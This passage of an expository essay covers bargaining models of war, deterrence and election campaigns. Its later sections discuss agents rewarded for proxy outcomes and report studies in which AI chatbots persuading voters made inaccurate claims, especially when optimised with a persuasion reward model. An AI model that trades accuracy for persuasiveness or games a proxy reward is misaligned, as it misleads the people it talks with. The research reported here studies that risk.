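Two rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of *p*. If they disagree, one may be biased. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that moods and national pride often made both sides too optimistic. If neither leader is biased, at least one side must have private information, such as a secret plan or a better idea of how well its troops fight. But both sides could avoid the losses of a war by sharing what they know, so Fearon asks what stops them.

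His answer is that they have reasons to mislead each other. A state that persuades its enemy that it is strong gets better terms, so weak states also claim to be strong, and nobody believes the claim. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

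In 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed boasts about Japan's army, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

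A state can make its claims more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army. This works because mobilising is costly or dangerous, so it may also bring on the war it was supposed to prevent.

War is possible even if both sides agree on *p*. Suppose each has an even chance of winning and A's costs are 10, but A doesn't know whether B's costs are 5 or 25 and thinks the two equally likely. B will concede up to 55 if its costs are 5 and up to 75 if they are 25. If A demands 55, it gets 55 for certain. If it demands 75, it is equally likely to get 75 or a war worth 40, which averages 57.5. A does better on average by demanding 75, although half the time this leads to a war that demanding 55 would have avoided.

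### What battles and offers reveal

Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, points out that an army can't pretend in battle to be better led or equipped than it is. Suppose B thinks A's army is equally likely to be strong, winning four battles in five, or ordinary, winning half. B should raise the probability that the army is strong from 50% to 62% if A wins the first battle, and to 80% if A wins the first three. B could still be wrong, since an ordinary army wins three in a row one time in eight.

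Offers can also reveal information. If an ordinary A would settle for 55 and a strong A only for 75, B can offer 55 and see whether A accepts. A refusal suggests that A is strong, but an ordinary A might also refuse in the hope of a better offer. B therefore learns something only if delay hurts an ordinary A more than a strong one, as it can when fighting continues. Game theorists call this screening, because a series of rising offers sorts opponents by how soon they settle.

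Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007) summarises several models that combine the two kinds of learning. In R. Harrison Wagner's model, the sides take turns making offers, and after each refusal one of them may win outright. In Slantchev's 2003 model, a battle moves only some territory, so the states can learn over several battles. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner also studied bargaining during war, and Ramsay cites their work for the idea that battles bring the sides' estimates closer together until a bargaining range opens.

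Powell found in 2004 that the sides settle before the first battle if the private information is only about the costs of fighting and they can make offers quickly. If it is about the odds of winning, they may have to fight at least once.

### Deals that nobody can trust

Some wars would happen even if both sides knew everything. They result from a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both. A's chance of winning is 30% now but will be 90% next year, and war costs each side 10. B can expect 130 from attacking now (70% of 200, minus 10). If B waits, A can give it at most 100 this year. Next year A can demand everything, because B would expect to gain nothing by fighting (10% of 100, minus 10). B therefore does better by attacking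 now.

Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave B 70 each year. B would have had 140 instead of 130, and A 60 instead of the 50 it can expect from the war. But A can't commit to handing over 70 once it is strong, and B knows this. More information wouldn't help, because B already understands A's position perfectly.

A similar problem arises if striking first gives a large advantage. Say A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, with costs of 10 each. A needs at least 60 to leave B alone, and B needs at least 50 to leave A alone, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every deal. European governments had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

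Powell shows that a large, rapid shift of power underlies both kinds of commitment problem. It also underlies a third kind, in which states bargain over something that affects their future strength, as they did over Czechoslovakia at the Munich conference of 1938.

He also uses the run-up to the Second World War to show that a lack of information doesn't explain every war. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions partly to find out. By 1939 it had a much clearer idea, and this made war more likely. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

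A state that can't trust any settlement may try to destroy the enemy's ability to break one. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they did not believe Hitler would keep a deal. But 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory, according to Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2007). If a commitment problem caused some of these, the fighting must have solved it in some other way.

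Leventoğlu and Slantchev model how fighting can solve a commitment problem. Each state is tempted to launch a surprise attack. A credible threat of a long and ruinous war would deter an attack, but neither state believes the other's threat, because both would want to settle soon after an attack. As the fighting destroys resources, there is less to gain from continuing, and the threats become credible enough to sustain a peace. By then, both states may be worse off than if they had given up the prize at the start. The model does not show how often fighting solves a commitment problem.

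### What the case studies show

In *How Wars End* (2009), Reiter combines the two explanations and tests them on more than twenty decisions about whether to end a war. He argues that leaders raise or lower their demands as they learn about the balance of power and the enemy's resolve, but may hold out for total victory if they expect the enemy to break a settlement.

He begins with cases that don't fit a simple theory of learning from battles. Many Japanese leaders knew during the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942 that they had lost the war, yet Japan refused to negotiate for years. In 1950 Truman decided to try to conquer North Korea before the fighting had turned in his favour. Both cases suggest that governments don't always lower their aims when the fighting goes badly.

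The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in a review of the book, reports Reiter's finding that about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended with the victor annexing the loser or changing its regime. Slantchev asks why the rest stayed limited if total victory is the surest way to overcome mistrust. Reiter answers that a state may decide it can't win or that the costs will rise too far. It may also capture territory that makes the enemy less dangerous, or find an outside power to guarantee the peace. Slantchev finds this reasonable but incomplete, because the two sides could have looked for a guarantor or divided the important territory without a war.

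Slantchev is less convinced by Reiter's account of why the Korean War went on for fifteen months after the exchange of prisoners had become the only obstacle to a ceasefire. Reiter argues that the United States feared a full exchange would strengthen the communist armies, since there were many more communist prisoners, and make them more likely to break the peace. Slantchev knows of no evidence for this, and neither does Elizabeth Stanley, whose book *Paths to Peace* he reviews alongside Reiter's. Stanley thinks that Stalin kept the Chinese fighting because the war benefited the Soviet Union, and that peace became possible after he died in March 1953. Slantchev offers a third possibility, that President Eisenhower's threat to extend the war to China changed communist policy. All three accounts fit the timing reasonably well. Slantchev takes this as a warning about case studies, because loose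 theories leave historians a lot of freedom to interpret events.

### What the battle data show

Ramsay used a US Army dataset to study 379 battles from 15 wars between 1904 and 1982. He split wars with several participants into pairs of enemies, which gave him 35 pairs, and identified each pair's last battle. He used battle days, the number of days a pair had spent in battle, to measure how much they could have learned.

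He tests two predictions. If wars begin because the sides disagree about who would win, each day of battle should bring their estimates closer together, and the chance that the war ends should keep rising. If many wars begin because one state called another's bluff, the chance should rise at first, as the bluffers give up, and then fall, because the states still fighting were not bluffing.

Ramsay found that the chance of a war ending rose over the first 30 or 40 battle days and then fell over a long period. It rose steeply again only in the longest wars, which he attributed to exhaustion. This pattern fits the second prediction better. Unexpectedly one-sided battles had no clear effect on whether a war ended.

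The test has some weaknesses. Battle days measure how long armies fought rather than how much their leaders learned. A falling curve could also appear if some pairs of enemies were more stubborn than others for any reason, because the less stubborn pairs would settle first. When Ramsay allowed for fixed differences between wars and decades, the relationship with battle days kept its shape but became less certain. If there were no relationship, one this strong would appear by chance about one time in nine. The data also leave out naval battles and mostly cover wars involving Western powers or Israel.

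In *Logics of War* (2013), Weisiger reaches a compatible conclusion using nine case studies and statistics on two centuries of interstate wars. He finds that when leaders expect an easy victory, they usually learn otherwise quickly and with fairly few deaths, and a negotiated peace becomes possible. Over-optimism therefore explains short wars better than it explains rare catastrophes such as the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, which killed a larger share of the people involved than any other modern war.

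### Talks as a tool of fighting

Most models let the two sides exchange offers whenever they like, and treat an offer as a genuine attempt to settle. Min, in *Words of War*, questions both assumptions. A government may refuse to talk because it fears looking weak. It may also talk without wanting a settlement, for example to gain time to regroup or to make the enemy look unreasonable. Min collected data on battles and negotiations in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and identified 189 periods of negotiation.

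One of Min's cases is the first Arab–Israeli war. Fighting stopped for a four-week truce in June 1948 while a UN mediator looked for a settlement. Israel used the time to bring in weapons and enlarge its army, and it was much stronger when fighting resumed in July.

This makes offers harder to interpret. If B proposes talks, A may conclude that B has become less confident, when B is waiting for a shipment of guns. A would then raise its estimate of its own chances when it should lower it, and the talks would move the two sides further from a deal.

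### Long wars and missing offers

The most common objection to the information-based models is that some wars last too long for them to explain. Powell cites an average of about fifteen months for 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985, 13 of which lasted at least three years. Civil wars last much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon argues that rebels and governments that have fought for a few years usually understand each other's strength and tactics well.

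A commitment problem could explain these wars, since it doesn't go away as the two sides learn. But Fearon sees a difficulty with this explanation too, because most interstate wars and perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, often after the two sides seem to have learned something from the fighting. If mistrust were the whole explanation, a war should end only when one side won or something outside the war made a deal enforceable.

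Fearon also points out that the sides in a war often go for months or years without making a serious offer, meaning one the other side might accept. In the standard models they make serious offers all the time. He tries to explain both the long wars and the missing offers with a model of a government fighting a rebel group that may be weak or strong. The government can eventually destroy a weak group but not a strong one, and only the rebels know which they are. The government wants to make a low offer that only weak rebels would accept. But once they accepted, it would know they were weak and could cut the terms the following year. Weak rebels foresee this and refuse. An offer generous enough to compensate them for the later cut would also attract strong rebels, who could take the money and go back to war.

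The government therefore can't use offers to learn whether the rebels are weak or strong, but it can learn this by fighting them. Suppose it starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, and that a weak group has an 80% chance of surviving each year. If the rebels are still there after five years, the probability that they are weak has fallen to about 25%, and after ten years to about 10%. At some point the government decides that the rebels are probably strong and makes an offer that either kind of group would accept.

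Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, extend this model and find that private information about military strength, but not about costs alone, can keep a war going for years, even if the sides can make offers as quickly as they like. When the sides can commit to an accepted offer, the chance of a settlement is highest early and late in the war and lowest in between. Ramsay's curve also falls and then rises in the longest wars, but he counted conquests as well as settlements, so his results are not a clean test of the model.

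This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty can't last. It works best for small insurgencies, where the main uncertainty is whether the rebels will survive. It seems less convincing for a war between two large armies on an open front, where each side can see much of what the other can do.

### When the prize changes

In the basic model, A's and B's values stay the same throughout the war, even when A lowers its minimum demand from 70 to 60. AlphaZero similarly revises its forecast *v* during a game while the meaning of the outcome *z* stays fixed. Truman's decision to stop pursuing a unified Korea by force fits this model, but his later demand about prisoners fits less well.

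In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) tries to explain aims that arise during the fighting. The two states in his model have full information and would both prefer peace, but they can still fight for a time because many settlements are possible and each state fears that giving in early would leave it with a worse one. Their demands depend on how much they can hurt each other and how much they can bear. This explains how the terms of a settlement can emerge from a war. But each state still cares only about its own share and its costs, so its values remain fixed.

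Stanley, in *Paths to Peace*, attributes the end of wars to changes in a country's governing coalition, since a new coalition may want different things. Slantchev replies that people may have brought in new leaders because they had concluded that the war was failing, in which case what they learned from the war helped to end it. Stalin's death is better evidence for Stanley's view, because the Korean War did not cause it.

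The bargaining model is harder to apply to a war that makes people want revenge. In the earlier example, after the battles, the two estimates were 0.7 and 0.6 and a range had opened between 60 and 70. Suppose B now shells A's capital, and A's voters become so angry that they would count the war as a gain of 5 for its own sake, even after subtracting what it costs them. A's cost *c*<sub>A</sub> is then −5, so A demands at least 75, while B still offers at most 70. A and B disagree less about who would win than they did when the war began, but there is no division of the territory that both prefer to fighting. B might still get peace by offering something other than land, such as handing over the officer who ordered the shelling, if A's voters would accept that.

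## Deterrence and limited war: success as something that does not happen

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so a state may do better by preventing a war than by winning one. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) wrote that the US military had until then existed chiefly to win wars but that, because of the atomic bomb, "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

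Brodie saw little hope of stopping every bomber or rocket, and one atomic bomb could wreck a city. But a government that expected to lose its own cities in return would have no reason to attack, even if it was sure to win. Retaliation need not be certain. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an unpunished attack and lose 1,000 if its victim retaliated. It would do better not to attack if it thought the chance of retaliation was above about 1%. Brodie therefore wanted the United States first to make sure it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. He thought war would remain possible, and he warned that the bomb would encourage aggression by any state that could use it without fear of retaliation.

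### Deterrence, defence and compellence

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by making it fear the consequences. Defence means being able to stop an attack or limit its damage. Anti-aircraft guns around a city are a defence, and they may also deter an attacker who expects them to work. Bombers that could only retaliate after an attack can protect the city only by deterring one.

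In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent act. In his example of deterrence, a driver parks across a road to stop others from driving through, and can then wait. To compel the parked car to move, another driver has to drive at it so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, and the opponent has to know how far to go. The American blockade of Iran's ports in 2026 was attempted compellence, because Iran had to do something, such as reopen the Strait of Hormuz, to end it. Everyone would see if Iran did so, though they might disagree about why.

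People often call both kinds of threat deterrence. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, used the word for American nuclear threats over Korea, but, as Arms Control Wonk (2017) points out, the United States was trying to make China stop fighting.

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the state that made it, so an opponent may doubt that the state will do it. A state can make its threat more believable by giving up its option to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy advances, and the enemy knows this. A threat also needs an assurance, because "one more step and I shoot" works only on someone who thinks that stopping will keep them alive. Even a believable threat leaves some doubt about exactly what will trigger it, so an opponent can advance in small steps. Schelling compares this to a child who has been told not to go in the water and who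 sits on the bank with bare feet in, then stands up, then wades, never taking a step big enough to start a quarrel.

### What fifty quiet years can show

A failure of deterrence is easy to see. From December 2021, President Biden warned Vladimir Putin that Russia would face severe sanctions if it invaded Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. Success is harder to identify because the absence of an attack can have other causes. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a study by the Dutch research institute HCSS, points out that the adversary may never have intended to attack, or may have lacked the means or the resolve. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) imagines putting a "No Elephants" sign on his front door; the absence of elephants inside would be poor evidence that the sign works.

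Some arithmetic shows how poor the evidence can be. Suppose the chance of an attack on a country is 2% a year without a deterrent threat and 1% with one, and each year is independent of the others. The probability of fifty years without an attack is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36 \ \text{ without the threat}, \qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \ \text{ with it}$$

The threat halves the danger, but a record with no attacks is only about 1.7 times as likely if the threat works as it is if the threat does nothing. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now be 62% confident that the threat works. It would take almost 300 years without an attack for that ratio to reach 20. One attack would more than cancel the evidence so far, since forty-nine years without an attack and one year with an attack are about 1.2 times as likely if the threat does nothing as they are if it works.

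A threat can also make war more likely, for example by convincing a nervous rival that it is about to be attacked. If the threat raised the yearly chance of war from 2% to 3%, the country would still have a 22% chance of avoiding war for fifty years, and its government would probably credit the threat. It is similarly hard to tell whether threats explain the absence of nuclear war since 1945. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that, whatever theorists claim, nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war.

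### Counting the threats that worked

Researchers can get more data by pooling many countries, but they then have to decide which pairs of states belong in the sample. Most pairs have no quarrel, and including them makes the estimated effect of deterrence too small. In an example from Achen and Snidal's *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), an alliance seems to cut the chance of war by 10 percentage points, but half the pairs in the sample never had hostile intentions, so the true effect on the other half is 20 points.

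Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied only crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the target. By their count, the defender's threat succeeded in 34 of 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined most of these cases and accepted only 10 as genuine, of which at most two were successes.

Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, notes that Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence was, but not on what showed that a state had meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as official statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence of serious intent, and dropped the Moroccan crisis of 1911 because they thought Germany had never seriously considered attacking France. Huth and Russett replied that Lebow and Stein had no consistent rules for judging intentions.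 Studies also disagreed about how to code the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists. Achen and Snidal found that one study coded it as a success for deterrence, another coded it as a failure, and a third left it out.

A threat may also achieve something even if the challenger was not about to attack, because without the threat the weaker state might have handed over territory to avoid a war. Fearon argues that the standard theory provides no way to determine how small a concession has to be for deterrence to have succeeded. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which presents a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985, deals with this by adding compromise as an outcome between success and failure.

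A crisis begins only after a state has decided to make a challenge, so data on crises leave out the rivals that stayed quiet, perhaps because deterrence worked on them. Better coding would not solve this deeper problem. Achen and Snidal consider the procedures in the case studies too biased to be of any use in testing the theory.

Fearon argues that threats made during a crisis should fail most often where they are most believable. Leaders who challenge a defender and then back down look weak at home, so opportunists avoid challenging a defender they expect to fight. The states that still challenge such a defender tend to be determined.

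Suppose a defender faces 100 rival states. Eighty are opportunists, which always back down if the defender answers their challenge with a threat of its own. The other 20 are determined, and only one in five of them backs down. If the defender looks weak beforehand, all 100 challenge it, but if it looks strong, only 10 do, all of them determined.

| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks strong |
|---|---|---|
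| Rivals that make a challenge | 100 | 10 |
| Rivals that then back down | 84 | 2 |
| Rivals that attack | 16 | 8 |
| Success rate of threats in a crisis | 84% | 20% |

The defender that looks strong suffers half as many attacks, but a researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that its threats rarely work.

Fearon finds this pattern in history. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts. German diplomats had thought the United States very unlikely to resist. When Theodore Roosevelt gathered a fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although Roosevelt's willingness to fight was doubtful. In July 1914, by contrast, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg apparently thought Russia was at least as likely as not to fight over Serbia, and he backed Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation convinced him that Russia would fight, but it didn't stop him.

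These cases fit the argument, but Fearon picked them to illustrate it. The low success rate that Lebow and Stein found also fits the argument, but they attribute it to strongly motivated leaders, who ignore warnings or react violently to them. Ten cases are too few to decide between the two explanations.

The dispute showed that the success rate of threats in a crisis is a bad estimate of how well deterrence works overall, but it did not produce a better one. Signorino and Tarar (2006), using data from two earlier studies, found that the chance of war does not rise or fall steadily with many of the factors involved, although earlier statistical models had assumed it did. Researchers have also looked at whether defence pacts prevent conflicts from starting, which comes closer to measuring the cases where deterrence works and no crisis begins. Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence*,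 maintain that the pacts do prevent conflicts, and that this finding holds under many of the changes their critics made to the research design. But states don't sign pacts at random, so this evidence also has a selection problem.

### Holding back in Korea

Deterrence can continue after a war has started. In a limited war, each side holds back some weapons or spares some targets because wider attacks might provoke something worse than losing. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints passages in which Schelling lists the limits each side observed in Korea. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River, the border with China. The communist side did not bomb South Korea, including the vital area around Pusan, or the American bases in Japan, and it fired on American ships only from the shore. Within those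 limits, the fighting was as intense as in the world wars.

Restraint can make sense even for a side that badly wants to win. Suppose victory in Korea was worth 20 units to the United States, and bombing Chinese bases would have raised its chance of victory from 30% to 50%. The average gain from bombing would have been 4 units. If the bombing also added a 2% chance of a world war that would do 1,000 units of harm, the average loss would have been 20. An analyst who counted only captured ground would overlook that loss and call the restraint a mistake.

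Enemies at war can't easily negotiate such limits. Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that they settle on limits both can recognise without discussion, such as a river, a coastline or a complete ban. In the Second World War neither side used poison gas. Allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which a complete ban avoided. The tacit ban on atomic weapons in Korea worked similarly. If one side breaks such a limit, neither can be sure of finding another in time, so even a losing side may prefer to respect it.

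Most limits help one side more than the other, so the sides bargain over the limits as well as over territory. In the Korean War, sparing China protected the bases behind the communist armies, and sparing Pusan and Japan protected the American ones. General MacArthur was trying to change this bargain when he pressed for a wider war. Limits also affect later wars. Schelling thought not using nuclear weapons in Korea helped make them weapons of last resort. A government that wanted to use them freely in future would have had a reason to use them in Korea even without a military need.

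A state may even prefer to have no agreed limits, because reliable limits, which make a war less destructive, also make starting one less frightening. For example, if the United States would answer a local attack with atomic weapons only when it thought it could keep the war limited, the Soviet Union could discourage it from using them by refusing to discuss limits in advance.

Some of the limits on the Korean War depended on secrecy. Soviet pilots fought American ones from November 1950, and according to Lawfare's review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, the US government found out and kept the secret for decades. Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they wanted to stop the war from spreading. Some strategists later believed that organised combat between Soviet and American troops would mean general war, though the two countries' pilots had already fought for more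 than two years without starting one.

Nobody knows how much of this restraint was necessary. American bombers might have been able to cross the Yalu without starting a world war, or restraint may have prevented one. The absence of a world war, like the fifty quiet years, is weak evidence either way.

### Rewarding an agent for quiet

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every year without an attack. This aim is clearer than most war aims and never changes, but the agent could still learn a bad policy. With the earlier figures, an agent that made no threats would get a perfect score in 36% of fifty-year runs. An agent would need about 2,300 years of experience with each of the two policies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them at the usual 5% significance level.

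A simulator could generate those years quickly, as self-play generated games for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's designers could simulate chess exactly because they knew its rules. But the designers of a deterrence simulator, including those who build the nuclear crises in which researchers test language models, have to decide how often a rival attacks when nobody threatens it, which researchers have been unable to establish.

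An agent that learns only from a record without attacks is in a worse position. Suppose maintaining the threat reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 a year, and an attack would reduce it by 100. If the threat cuts the yearly risk of attack from 2% to 1%, it prevents an average loss of 1 a year, ten times the reward given up to maintain it. But if the agent tries both policies and sees no attack under either, the years without the threat look better by 0.1, so it learns to drop the threat. Even fifty years without an attack are compatible with a yearly risk of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A designer can add an assumed risk and a penalty for attacks, but the agent is then acting on the designer's guess.

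Governments have the same difficulty, though they can also look for other evidence, such as intercepted orders or an army gathering at the border. A machine could use that evidence too, but it could not learn what the evidence meant from a yearly reward for quiet alone.

Training the agent on real crises would at least show it some attacks, but it could also teach it to look weak. This would happen if it faced the 100 rivals in the table and were rewarded according to how often its threats worked once a crisis had begun. Looking weak would raise its success rate from 20% to 84%, but it would suffer twice as many attacks.

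## Election campaigns: politics with a fixed win condition

Elections are the part of politics most like a board game. The law sets a date, a way of counting ballots and a rule for naming the winner, so a campaign manager can score the result +1 or −1, much as AlphaZero's designers scored chess. If only two candidates have a chance, the contest is also close to zero-sum. If machines had failed to master political strategy only because it lacks a win condition, they should have mastered election campaigns by now.

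### Dividing money among districts

Game theorists often model a campaign as a Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921. Two players simultaneously divide limited resources among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. Suppose two parties each divide $6 million, in whole millions, among three districts and need to win two of them to win the election. An even split of 2, 2 and 2 loses to 3, 3 and 0. But 3, 3 and 0 loses to 4, 1 and 1, which loses to the even split.

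Any spending plan loses if the rival party knows it, because the rival can ignore the district where the first party spends most and outspend it by $1 million in each of the other two. Each party therefore does best to choose at random among several plans. With a well-chosen mix, it does at least as well as its opponent on average.

In American presidential elections, the districts are states of very different sizes. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there, and a majority of electoral votes wins the election. Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, worked out how two candidates should divide their resources under this system. In their model, if the candidates spend *r* and *d* in a state, each undecided voter there chooses the first candidate with probability *r*/(*r* + *d*), so, unlike in Blotto, the bigger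 spender isn't certain to win the state.

Suppose the candidates spend equally in a state with *v* electoral votes and *n* undecided voters. Three things determine what an extra dollar is worth to one of them:

1. The dollar raises each undecided voter's probability of choosing that candidate by about 1/(4*r*), so it does less where the candidates already spend a lot.
2. A small rise in that probability adds votes in proportion to *n*, but the random variation in the total grows only with √*n*. The chance of carrying the state therefore rises in proportion to √*n*.
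3. Carrying the state brings *v* electoral votes.

The extra dollar is therefore worth an amount proportional to *v*√*n*/*r*. A candidate should move money between states until this is the same everywhere, and since *n* is roughly proportional to *v*, that gives

$$r \propto v\sqrt{n} \propto v^{3/2}$$

A campaign should spend eight times as much money in a state with 40 electoral votes as in a state with 10. Brams and Davis calculate that this makes voters in the largest states up to three times as attractive to campaigns as voters in the smallest.

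The rule is stable only against small changes. A candidate can beat it by abandoning some states and spending the savings elsewhere. With three states, for example, an allocation of 3, 3 and 0 beats one of 2, 2 and 2. The rule also fits real campaigns less well than it first appeared to. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975), in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*, found that much of the apparent support arose because large states tended to be competitive, although some bias towards large states remained.

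The economist David Strömberg's *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* models how a candidate can maximise the chance of winning a majority in the Electoral College. The model allocates resources to states that are likely to have a very close result and to decide the election. Using opinion polls from September of the election year, Strömberg found that its allocations closely resembled those of actual campaigns. Campaigns therefore seem to be fairly good at deciding where to spend, but they have much more trouble changing votes.

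### How many votes a campaign moves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines the results of 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and reports nine new experiments run with a national canvassing organisation. Its best estimate is that these methods have zero effect on which candidate people vote for in a general election. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of election day persuaded about 1 voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data was 1 in 175.

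Rival campaigns cancelling out each other's efforts can't explain this, because most of these experiments compared voters whom a campaign had contacted with similar voters whom it had not, and the rival usually couldn't tell which was which. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the autumn voters have heard the arguments they care to remember, and that most of them choose by party label. In ballot measures, where no party label appears, contact changed votes by about 3 percentage points on average. Contact months before a general election also often had an effect, but the effect faded before people voted.

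Some campaigns have found exceptions. In a brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing group Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find persuadable voters. In one state, this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations. The group did not find such voters everywhere, and its experiments did not measure what a candidate gains by changing position or getting supporters to turn out.

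An effect of 1 in 800 is also very hard to learn from. A simple experiment would need about 2.5 million voters in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A campaign that looked only at who won would learn far less, since the United States has held 60 presidential elections. By comparison, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess.

Campaigns can learn faster by testing advertisements in surveys. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 tests of candidate videos that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning groups around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The tests covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Respondents watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how they would vote.

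| Elections | Average effect on stated vote, in points | Spread of true effects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The spread for 2018 is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The differences are small, but an advertisement can easily be 50% better or worse than average. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate of $200 per vote from earlier research on television. At that price, a $5 million budget buys 25,000 votes with average advertisements and 37,500 with ones that are 50% better. In their simulations, a campaign does best when it spends 10–13% of its media budget on tests.

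They also checked whether features such as an angry tone, new facts or an ordinary citizen as the speaker predicted which advertisements worked. Almost none did so consistently, and features that helped in 2018 often did not help in 2020. A program trained on one election could therefore learn lessons that are wrong for the next, even though the rule for winning is the same.

These survey effects are consistent with the zero effect found in field experiments. Survey respondents watch the whole advertisement and answer at once, whereas voters at home may ignore or forget it. The errata give a conversion factor of about 100, so an advertisement that moves survey answers by 1.5 points would move real votes by only about 0.015 points.

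### Chatbots as persuaders

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on whether conversations with AI can do better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the preprint of the *Science* paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

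The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts or apparent facts. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

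Goodhart's law predicts something like this, since the reward measured persuasion and not accuracy. But the false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

The *Nature* paper by Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked with a chatbot that favoured one of them. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video advertisements in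 earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

These chatbots also made inaccurate claims. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the inaccuracies were uneven and occurred despite instructions to be truthful. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how voters would respond in a real campaign.

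*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In text conversations, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

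Most of the AI's advantage had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. For a campaign, this means a conversation in the spring has little effect left by November, and one in the autumn has to compete with everything else voters hear.

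### Chatbots on the campaign trail

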